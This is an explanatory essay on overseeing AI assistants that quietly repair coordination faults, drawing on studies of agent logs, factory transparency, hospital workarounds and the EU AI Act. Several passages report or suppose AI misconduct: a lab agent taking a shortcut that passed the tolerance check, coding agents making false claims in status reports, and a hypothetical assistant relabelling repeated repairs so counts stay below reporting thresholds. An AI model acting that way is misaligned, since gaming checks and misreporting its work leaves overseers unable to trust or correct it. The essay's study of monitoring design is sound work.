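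A trial with a background assistant would be harder to run. Oh and colleagues asked people to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, but people would not feel that urge for reminders they didn't know the assistant was sending. Researchers would have to look for missed deliveries and confused colleagues instead. The trial would also have to last longer, because if a fault occurs at random about once a month, four working days have only about a one-in-six chance of including it. People can also postpone work until the assistant returns, as some of Oh and colleagues' participants did, so some of the disruption may appear only after the trial ends.

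Withdrawing AI help can also have side effects. *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains*, by Xu, Velez and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people whose AI help had been disrupted were more likely to accept its wrong answers afterwards. A planned trial without the AI may not have this effect, but it would be unwise to assume that people will be more careful when they return to it.

Where workers cover for a machine, the trial has to keep the machine running without their help. The airport could run its robots on a closed concourse for a night, with nobody to restart them, and count how often they stop. Passengers cause many of the stops, so the count would be lower than on a normal day, but the administrators would still learn something from it. The minibus company could ask its drivers to follow the software's route exactly for a week, at legal speeds, and promise to ignore their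 passenger ratings. The university's test would be the easiest, since someone could give Copilot the full log for an afternoon and ask it a question.

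## Would showing people everything solve the problem?

Showing the manager everything the assistant does seems simpler and less disruptive than switching it off for a few weeks to find out what it repairs. The software already logs the assistant's actions, so the building firm would only have to give her the log. But people who have such logs often miss what matters in them, and a complete log can harm the people whose lapses it contains.

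### One fly in place of the group

Sometimes only the record of an agent's steps can reveal a fault. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes such a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology lab, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work.

The lab had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and an agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. The lab's method is to average the data for each fly and then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of tracking data to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the lab's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The fieldwork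 notes call the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With other flies, the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described another fault that is harder to see. An agent has to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging, but only while the fly is walking, so it has to line up two files frame by frame. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

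Ryo doesn't read everything the agent did. He looks at a plot of the fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The check is good and takes seconds, but the legs still alternate after a shift of one frame. To catch that fault, he has to know it can happen and look for it.

Passi and Singh conclude that people need four things to oversee an agent:

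- knowledge of what it can do and how it tends to fail
- a sufficient view of what it is doing
- control over what it may do
- the ability to step in before a small fault becomes a serious one

They found that agent developers concentrate on the last of these and sometimes on control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of the work. The building firm's manager can already stop her assistant at any time, but she has no reason to. With a full log, she would see more of its work but still not know what to look for.

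The evidence comes from one laboratory, where finding agents' mistakes was the team's job. Most users have less time and expertise, so they would probably find fewer mistakes.

### Ninety messages about presidents

Passi and Singh take their example of an unreadable log from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). A team of five agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and gave the wrong answer. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

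Epperson and colleagues asked six people with a background in computer science to find the errors in this log and in a similar one. They had 15 minutes for each, and typically spent about ten minutes reading before they tried a change. They found real errors, such as an agent that misread a table of baseball statistics. But unlike the manager, they had the right answer and knew that the agents had got it wrong, because the researchers had told them.

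The researchers had chosen questions on which these agents kept failing, so the logs may be longer than usual. But newer models can be just as wordy. The scheduling agents that kept thanking each other averaged 162 messages per meeting.

### A clearer display and more confidence

A better layout may be all the log needs. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three small studies at a large technology company, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its steps, summaries and screenshots.

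One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, although the information was on their screens.

The researchers then tested different summaries of the log. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. But people often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the steps.

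For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

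The difference in accuracy is two answers out of 48, which could easily be chance. But with only 12 participants, who could also look up the answers themselves, the study can't rule out a real gain. The new display did save time, but it also made people more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

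*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people watching an agent live had to divide their attention between its written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other.

### What experienced users do instead

Even people who understand agents well don't try to see everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

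The developers oversaw their agents at four points. They set limits beforehand, for example by listing files the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with the agent. They occasionally watched it run, and they reviewed the result. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They gave agents small tasks, which left little to watch. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts, each of which can fail.

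| Shortcut | When it can fail |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The agent departs from its plan |
| If the tests pass, the code is right | No test covers the fault |
| A quick look will show any problem | The result looks plausible, like the plot shifted by one frame |
| The agent can be trusted on unfamiliar subjects | The reader can't recognise a mistake |

The developers were selective about when they used these shortcuts. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on software meant only for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts a necessary way to adapt to having more material than anyone can read.

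People often miss faults when they check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

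In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required test, but it was often the wrong one. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

Most of this research is about whether people can tell that an answer is wrong, so it applies mainly to false success. An unreported repair is probably harder to find in a log, because the answer is right and nothing prompts the reader to look. The manager might read that her planning meeting had moved to Thursday, see that everyone could attend, and carry on.

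### When nearly every notice is harmless

The assistant could instead send the manager a short notice about each repair. She would have less to read, but she wouldn't need most of the notices and might stop paying attention to them.

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that attention can fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but in 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the true difference may be much smaller. But if one success can restore people's trust, a stream of notices about successful repairs is unlikely to keep them alert.

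Suppose the assistant sends the manager 40 notices a week, one of which says that the supplier has confirmed late. If she opens one notice in ten at random, she has only about an 8% chance of reading two or more of the supplier notices in five weeks. If she opens half of them, the chance rises to about 81%, but she has to read 100 notices. She could therefore receive every notice and still not know that the supplier is always late.

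The personal assistant built on OpenClaw had an extreme form of the same problem, since it recorded its filter's failure in a log that nobody read.

### Why some repairs should stay quiet

Reading every notice would be a poor use of the manager's time, even if she had enough of it. Coordination work is largely small adjustments, most of which are of no interest once they have worked. Nobody wants a message each time a computer resends part of a file. Similarly, an assistant that reports every mistyped address and second reminder gives the manager back much of the work she wanted to hand off.

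Researchers who want better oversight also see problems with making users check everything. Passi and Singh write that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking users about every decision would overburden them, although participants in their first study wanted more questions, especially if they came all at once. Dissanayake and colleagues think that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating.

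Quiet repair is also faster. If a delivery driver is waiting at the wrong gate, the assistant should send the right directions at once. It can explain later if anyone needs it.

A manager can keep a log in case she needs it without reading the whole thing, and this is mostly harmless if the log contains only software's actions. But coordination work involves other people, and they may change what they do when they know that someone can see it.

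### What factory workers hid from their managers

The best evidence of this comes from *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), a study of a mobile-phone factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people. Managers could see all the way across the factory floors, hat colours showed everyone's role, and a board beside each line displayed its hourly output. Three students who had grown up in China took jobs on the assembly lines for a month. Only three managers knew who they were.

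The other workers taught the students faster ways to do their jobs, and taught them to stop using these methods when a manager came near. Managers wore coloured hats, so workers could see them coming from far away. In one job, workers were supposed to attach barcode stickers one at a time and then take out each circuit board to scan it. When nobody was watching, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll. One student estimated that workers could then attach the stickers at least four times as fast. Bernstein noticed that lines produced less when managers were supervising them.

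The workers were paid a flat rate, so they had no financial reason to work faster or to hide it. They wanted to meet their targets without having to explain themselves. A line leader said, "we need to fix first, explain later". A training coordinator who had started on the lines said workers easily found better methods but didn't have the data managers would ask for.

The output board was the most visible record on the line, but managers could learn very little from it. One student noticed that it showed exactly 100% of the target every hour. The worker responsible for the count wrote down 240 when the hour was nearly up, without looking at the computer. Another worker said the line always met its goals by the end of the day. If so, the board was right about the day as a whole, but it hid which hours had gone badly.

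Bernstein then ran an experiment at the factory and found that giving groups of workers modestly more privacy significantly improved their lines' performance, and that the improvement lasted. He concluded that privacy gave workers room to experiment and protected them from distraction. *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) describes his broader finding that people who feel exposed hide anything unusual to avoid explaining it, and sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

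These results are a strong argument against watching everything, but they don't show that hiding repairs is harmless. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, so managers had no obvious way to learn about the faster sticker method and pass it on to other lines. Some lines also used more people than the official plan allowed. One student counted 17 workers at 13 stations, and the extra workers had to leave when an important visitor came. The extra workers could therefore make managers believe the planned number was enough to meet the target, much as the speeding minibus drivers made the software's time estimates look right.

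Some of the shortcuts may also have been unsafe or careless. Workers offered to teach one student to inspect two phones at once, until a colleague objected that she was too new. An operator said the hidden methods caused no problems with quality or safety, but managers who didn't know about the methods could hardly check that claim.

An assistant has no pride to protect and doesn't get tired of explaining, so it probably wouldn't react to a log the way the factory workers reacted to their managers, but the people it deals with might. If the site engineer at the building firm knows that the manager sees every meeting he turns down, he may accept them all and come unprepared. The log would then look better, but the manager would know less about how busy the engineer is.

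### Whose lapse was it?

Many of the assistant's repairs begin with something someone did or forgot to do. The clerk confirmed late, the engineer turned down a meeting, or a foreman wrote down the wrong address. A complete log of repairs is therefore also a list of people's lapses, with names and dates. A human secretary would know about most of these lapses, but would forget many and be discreet about others. Software can keep them all for years, and anyone with access can search them by name in seconds.

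Star and Strauss argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that people negotiate over which work is visible. The supplier's clerk can't take part in such a negotiation. She works for another company and may not know the log exists, so she can't correct it or explain what happened.

Her case also shows how an accurate log can lead a manager to blame the wrong person. A manager who searched it for the person responsible would find five late confirmations from the clerk and might complain to her employer, even though the manager's own Tuesday meeting is what needs to change.

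A complete log can also shift blame to its reader. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for failures that others' decisions caused. At 40 notices a week, the manager would receive more than 2,000 a year. If a problem in one of them later became expensive, her employer could point out the assistant had informed her, even though nobody could reasonably have expected her to read them all.

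Silence doesn't always protect people, though. If the assistant quietly finds another time whenever the overworked engineer turns down a meeting, nobody learns that he needs help. The assistant could ask him whether he wants to raise his workload with the manager, which would give him a say in what she hears.

### A test for quiet repairs

A reasonable rule would let an assistant make a repair without alerting anyone if the repair is rare, can be undone without much loss, and has a cause that doesn't affect anything else. This rule is an inference from the research, and none of these studies tested it, but parts of it have some support. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest considering the stakes and how easily an action can be reversed when deciding whether to prompt a closer look, and Magentic-UI already requests approval before an irreversible action.

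| The assistant's repair | Rare? | Easy to undo? | Isolated cause? | Can it stay quiet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a mistyped postcode on one order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves one meeting because an architect is ill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves the planning meeting for the fifth week running | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pays a non-refundable fee to change a crane booking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
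| Resends emails that bounced from three suppliers | Yes, for each supplier | Yes | No, the firm's email settings are wrong | No |

Each condition prevents a different kind of loss. If the same repair keeps recurring, removing its cause may save more work than repeating it. If nobody can undo a repair, the manager needs to hear about it while she can still choose something else. The third condition covers faults that look trivial one at a time, such as the bounced emails. The agent that used one fly to represent the group would also fail this condition, because although its answer was right that time, it might use the same method on the next set of flies.

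The answers can change over time. On Monday, the assistant can easily move Thursday's meeting back to Tuesday, but by Wednesday it can't. If the building work starts on Friday, there may also be no room for another delay. The assistant should therefore report a repair that uses the last spare day, even if it is the first of its kind.

The assistant also can't tell whether a repair is rare unless something keeps count. Even quiet repairs must be recorded, though nobody has to read the record until the count rises. Someone must also decide when a repair stops being rare. If the manager wants to hear about anything that happens three weeks in a row, she will learn about the supplier in the third week. With a limit of two weeks, she will learn sooner but receive more notices about coincidences.

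The rule suits software better than people. The factory workers used their sticker method every day, so the rule would have required them to report it, and managers could then have introduced it on other lines. But watching the workers closely enough to enforce the rule might have stopped them from inventing such methods. The building firm's manager doesn't face that trade-off with her assistant. She can require it to tell her that confirmations have arrived after the planning meeting five weeks in a row, and she can move the meeting without knowing the clerk's name.

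## What should oversight make visible?

When a repair is frequent, hard to undo or likely to affect other work, the building firm's assistant should tell the manager about it. A useful message shows her how close the repair is to failing and helps her remove the cause. Studies of nurses, aircraft and AI agents suggest six things it should include.

### A record of one repair

Here is the record the assistant could send in the fifth week, with the evidence that supports each line.

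| What the record states | Entry for the supplier | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Confirmation due on Monday arrived on Wednesday | Departments that caused problems for nurses often never heard about them |
| Workaround | Two reminders sent, planning meeting moved from Tuesday to Thursday | Airport staff kept a robot running by removing its scrubbers, which hid that it no longer cleaned |
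| Original cause | Not known. All five confirmations came on a Wednesday, so the supplier may settle its schedule on Tuesdays | An alert without a cause left the OpenClaw operator unable to act |
| Who can remove it | The project manager, who sets the deadline and the meeting | Nurses often turned to friends instead of people who could correct the problem |
| Recurrence | Fifth week running | Hospital staff saw a fault that affected one patient as a one-off |
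| Margin left | One working day, Friday, before next week's deliveries begin | The 747's crew knew about the engine but not that the autopilot had reached its limit |

The record leaves out the clerk's name, which the manager doesn't need in order to move her meeting.

The cause is the hardest line to fill in. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), the operator's account of the OpenClaw assistant, sets a rule that any program passing on an error must keep the original cause. This works when an error message contains the cause, but the building firm's assistant has no email explaining why the supplier is late. If the form required a cause, a language model might invent a plausible one, so "Not known" has to be an acceptable answer. The agents in Dip and colleagues' experiments similarly needed permission to say that they couldn't determine a count. A clue, such as five Wednesdays in a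 row, would still give the manager a good reason to ring the clerk and ask.

Nobody appears to have tested a record with all six lines. The closest test is Zhu and colleagues' experiment with four required fields, but that experiment covered only visible failures and no successful repairs.

### Counting repairs before anything fails

A single record can't show that repairs are becoming more common. In the earlier example, the assistant could repair 30 faults a week, and the manager saw no failures until the fourth week. If the software had counted those faults by type, the manager might have noticed the increase sooner.

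| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late supplier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double bookings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong delivery addresses | 2 | 7 | 16 | 36 |
| All faults | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Failures the manager sees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Wrong addresses more than tripled in the second week, and by the third they made up 16 of the 20 faults. The manager could have looked into them then and perhaps found that somebody had loaded an old address list. If she had replaced it before the fourth week, the assistant would have had only four faults left to repair.

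The late supplier also needs attention, because the same repair will recur for as long as the meeting stays on Tuesday. The number in that row never rises, so an alarm for rising numbers would miss it. The count should therefore show repairs that recur at a steady rate as well as those that are becoming more frequent.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

Several other measures could support the record and the count, but few have had a proper test.

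| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check an agent's claims against the log | Tested on 2,356 claims by coding agents |
| Pass on the full original requirement with a message | Tested on damaged notes in invented office tasks |
| Label claims by the strength of their evidence | Before-and-after figures from one job on one assistant |
| Plant faults to test the alarms | Used on one assistant, without a comparison |
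| Have a person read the output every week | Used on one assistant, without a comparison |
| Send the record to someone who can remove the cause | Indirect evidence from hospitals |
| Signal when a correction is larger than usual | Design proposal |
| Mark messages that an assistant has altered | Design proposal |
| Withdraw the assistant to find hidden repairs | Design proposal |

### When a correction is larger than usual

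Norman suggested in 1989 that an autopilot could signal when it was correcting more than usual, or at least more than when the crew had switched it on. He wanted it to give continual feedback and warned against adding an alarm to each instrument that goes off at a fixed value, because such alarms were already numerous and unreliable.

The building firm's figures show why an alarm threshold is hard to choose. An alarm set at 25 repairs a week would not have gone off until the fourth week, when the failures began. One set at ten, twice the usual number, would have gone off in the second week. But if an ordinary week brings an average of five unrelated faults, chance will produce ten or more in about 3% of weeks. The manager could easily tolerate the resulting one or two false alarms a year. With 20 separate counts like this, she would get about two false alarms every three weeks and might start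 ignoring the alarms.

Somebody also has to define "usual". If the software compares each week only with the week before, repairs can grow by 5% a week without looking unusual, even though they double within 15 weeks. Norman's other comparison, with the time when the machine took over, would reveal the increase.

Thresholds can also encourage people and agents to stay just below them. Suppose the manager hears about any repair that happens three weeks in a row, and the assistant's training has rewarded it for bothering her less. It might record the moved meeting as a late confirmation one week and a calendar conflict the next, so that neither count reaches three. This could also happen by accident if the assistant's descriptions of the same repair vary from week to week.

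The software can make this harder by counting the assistant's actions instead of its descriptions of them. If the planning meeting has moved five times, the software would record five moves, however the assistant describes them. It would also help if nobody treated a low count as a sign of good work, since that can encourage misreporting, as with the factory workers who wrote 240 on the board every hour, knowing their managers hoped to see that number.

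### Who should write the record?

Having an agent record its own repairs is convenient but not very reliable. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of coding agents' reports. Passi and Singh argue that developers shouldn't leave auditing to the agent, because its explanation of its own work can be coherent but wrong.

The software around the agent can keep a separate record. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that logs each exchange with a model, along with the model's identity and a code calculated from the text. The platform also stores the reviewer's name and comments. If anyone later changes the text, the code no longer matches. But the code doesn't show whether the text was true in the first place, so a false "on track" message would still get a valid code.

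In software logs, a repair also looks like any other action. The entry "meeting moved from Tuesday to Thursday" is the same whether the supplier was late or the manager had a dentist's appointment. The agent is better able to explain that the reminders and the new meeting time had the same cause.

It therefore makes sense for the software to fill in the dates, the number of reminders, how often the meeting has moved and how many days are left. The agent can then add how these events are connected and its best guess at the cause. If the agent mentions one reminder but the log contains two, the software can point out the difference. Yang and colleagues cite a similar recommendation by Hasan and Biswas that coding agents' status reports be tied to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made and checks of the result.

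Comparing claims with the log won't catch a repair the agent never mentions. But the software could look for actions that often indicate a repair, such as a second reminder or a meeting that moves twice, and ask the agent to explain any that have no record. The agent might still give a poor explanation, but it could no longer hide the repair just by not mentioning it.

The log may also be incomplete or held by the wrong party. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a decision, no single log contains all of it. If the supplier also used an agent, the reason for the delay might be in the supplier's log, which the manager can't see. *Right to History* (2026) notes that when an agent runs on a personal computer, no outside provider controls the log. The user is then responsible for the agent, its oversight and the evidence of what it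 did.

Software that keeps the record shouldn't also make repairs. Wu's auditing tool also corrected the assistant's list of scheduled jobs, and a bug in the tool kept creating the same duplicate entry. Wu then restricted audits to reporting findings.

### Showing what a claim rests on

Even an honest record mixes facts, such as the five Wednesday emails, with guesses based on them, such as the supplier's Tuesday schedule. Wu had the OpenClaw assistant add a "strongly supported" or "weakly supported" label to claims that connected different subjects. In one job, labelled claims went from none to about nine a day, and the kinds of fabrication Wu was trying to prevent fell by 53% to 92%. But Wu introduced several safeguards together, so the labels may have contributed only a little.

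A label is still the agent's own judgement, but links to the five emails would let the manager check the pattern herself. Passi and Singh similarly recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. However, links only help people who open them, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a display that linked claims to evidence made people more confident when they accepted wrong answers.

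Oversight also needs to show how an assistant changes the messages it passes on. If it shortens the supplier's email, it could label its version "summary" and attach the original. The manager could then see that "delivery Thursday" had begun as "probably Thursday, if the lorry is repaired". The label seems to be untested, but Sun and colleagues' experiment supports attaching the original, since restoring the full requirement stopped the next agent from choosing forbidden actions.

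Labels can also help software separate different kinds of messages. Wu tags automatic alerts so that the software can remove them from the chat history before a model reads it. Without the tags, a model mixed an old alert into its answer to an unrelated question.

### Getting the record to someone who can act

A good record is of little use if it goes to the wrong person. In Tucker and Singer's hospital programme, work areas did better when a senior manager took charge of the fixes, which gives some indirect support for assigning responsibility. The programme also shows the risk of collecting problems and leaving them unsolved.

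Who can act depends partly on where the cause lies. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls from those that several organisations run under agreed rules, and from open environments such as the internet, where nobody is in charge. The manager can move her own meeting today. If the only solution were for the supplier to settle its schedule earlier, she could ask for this or put a deadline in the next contract, but couldn't order it. The record should then name the person at her firm who deals with the supplier, so that there is someone specific to contact.

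Organisations also need to give that person authority. Passi and Singh want them to decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its steps or escalate a concern, and to treat this as part of the person's job.

The manager may still ignore the record. Sending one record per cause instead of one per repair would reduce the number she gets. It might also help to end each record with a question for her to decide, such as "Move the planning meeting to Thursdays permanently?" In Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments, the professor learned from her agent's question that there was a choice to make. If the manager hasn't answered after three weeks, the assistant could ask again or send the record to a colleague. These details would need testing, since a reminder about an unread record is one more message for her to read.

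### Planting faults to test the alarms

An empty list of repairs may mean that nothing went wrong or that the recording has stopped. Wu distinguishes the two by breaking a rule on purpose, seeing whether the check for it reports the violation, and undoing the damage. This exposed the 67 checks that had never tested anything. It also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own instructions, so they passed whatever the rest of the code contained.

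Wu later planted 16 faults. Ten repeated known incidents and six tested suspected weak points. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu added new checks following earlier misses. This is good evidence that the checks work on those faults, but much weaker evidence that they would catch faults nobody has thought of.

The building firm could try this with an invented supplier, which is safer than a real one because nobody will book a crane for its deliveries. A colleague would send the supplier's confirmations late for three weeks, and the manager would see whether a record reached her.

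The alarm also needs a route that doesn't depend on the system it monitors. Wu requires that failures in the message-delivery program be reported through another channel. If the building firm's manager can learn of problems only through the assistant, she won't find out when the assistant itself stops working.

### Reading the output and switching the assistant off

During the weekly half hour of reading, Wu does no programming and looks for needless alerts, late messages, thin content and poor answers.

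Successful repairs leave the output looking normal, so the building firm's manager could also review a few repairs picked at random from the log, including some the assistant had not told her about. She might then notice if the assistant's rule for which repairs to leave unreported was too permissive.

Withdrawing the assistant for a trial period can also test the records. If the Tuesday meeting then begins without delivery dates, and no record mentions that the assistant usually moves the meeting, the manager has found a repair missing from the records. No published trial seems to have used a withdrawal this way.

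### What an incident report should add

Some faults need more than a six-line account, such as those whose repair eventually fails or nearly causes harm. Ezell and colleagues have proposed what reports of AI agent incidents should contain. Wu would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. These two facts would show an organisation which faults its monitoring misses and who catches them instead.

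The organisation also has to decide what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh would include cases where the agent used the wrong method or an unauthorised tool, even if no security breach occurred. By that definition, the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group would prompt a report even though its answer was acceptable. They also advise organisations to make access to the relevant logs a condition of adopting an agent, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

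### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logs and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

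An assistant that only arranges meetings probably won't be high-risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, as long as they don't materially influence a decision. But the exemption never covers profiling, so if the building firm's assistant scored the site engineer's behaviour to decide what work to give him, the assistant could well fall under the Act.

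The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the systems' operation (European Commission, *Article 12*). The article doesn't mention repairs, and according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the Act has no term for a single step in an agent's run. A draft European standard on logging, which could supply more detail, was open for comment until 20 August 2026.

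Oversight is a separate duty from recording. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stop it, and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A hidden repair can make detection harder because it removes the visible effects of a dysfunction. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty and still fail to support oversight. For example, a log might list a late email and a moved meeting without connecting them.

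*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes that logs record who made the final decision, changes in who has authority, and "repair episodes". This is an argument about how to apply Article 12, which doesn't itself require these records.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that organisations using high-risk systems must also monitor them, assign competent people to oversee them and keep system logs for at least six months. Six months of logs are enough to reveal a weekly fault, but a yearly fault would normally appear only once and look like a one-off unless somebody kept a longer record.

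An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing a system. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, a route for raising problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A repair record could supply much of this evidence.

### Would anyone have to report a repaired fault?

The EU AI Act almost certainly doesn't require a provider to report a failure if repairing it prevented any serious harm. Providers of high-risk systems must report a "serious incident", which the Act defines by its outcome, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. These outcomes include death, serious harm to someone's health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some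 other cases, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page.

This duty is in a different chapter from the logging rules, and it still starts on 2 August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk moved to 2027 and 2028, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until then.

According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's 2025 draft guidance interprets "incident" more broadly, to include unplanned deviations in a system's performance, particularly those that could do harm. Even this might exclude the case of the late supplier, because the assistant performed as intended and the fault lay in the firm's own timetable. A system's switch to a weaker backup model would fit the description better, but the provider would have to report it only if it led to one of the serious outcomes.

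The American laws set an even higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report such incidents. Neither law requires a building firm to report how its assistant behaves.

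SB 53 covers concealment when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An assistant that doesn't mention reminding a supplier's clerk does not meet the second condition.

Article 26 of the EU's rules for organisations that use high-risk AI systems covers risks as well as incidents. If a hospital discovers that its system for prioritising emergency patients has been running on a weaker backup model for weeks, it might therefore have to inform the provider and the authorities even if no patient has been harmed. But the hospital can report the switch only if it learns of it from a person or a record.
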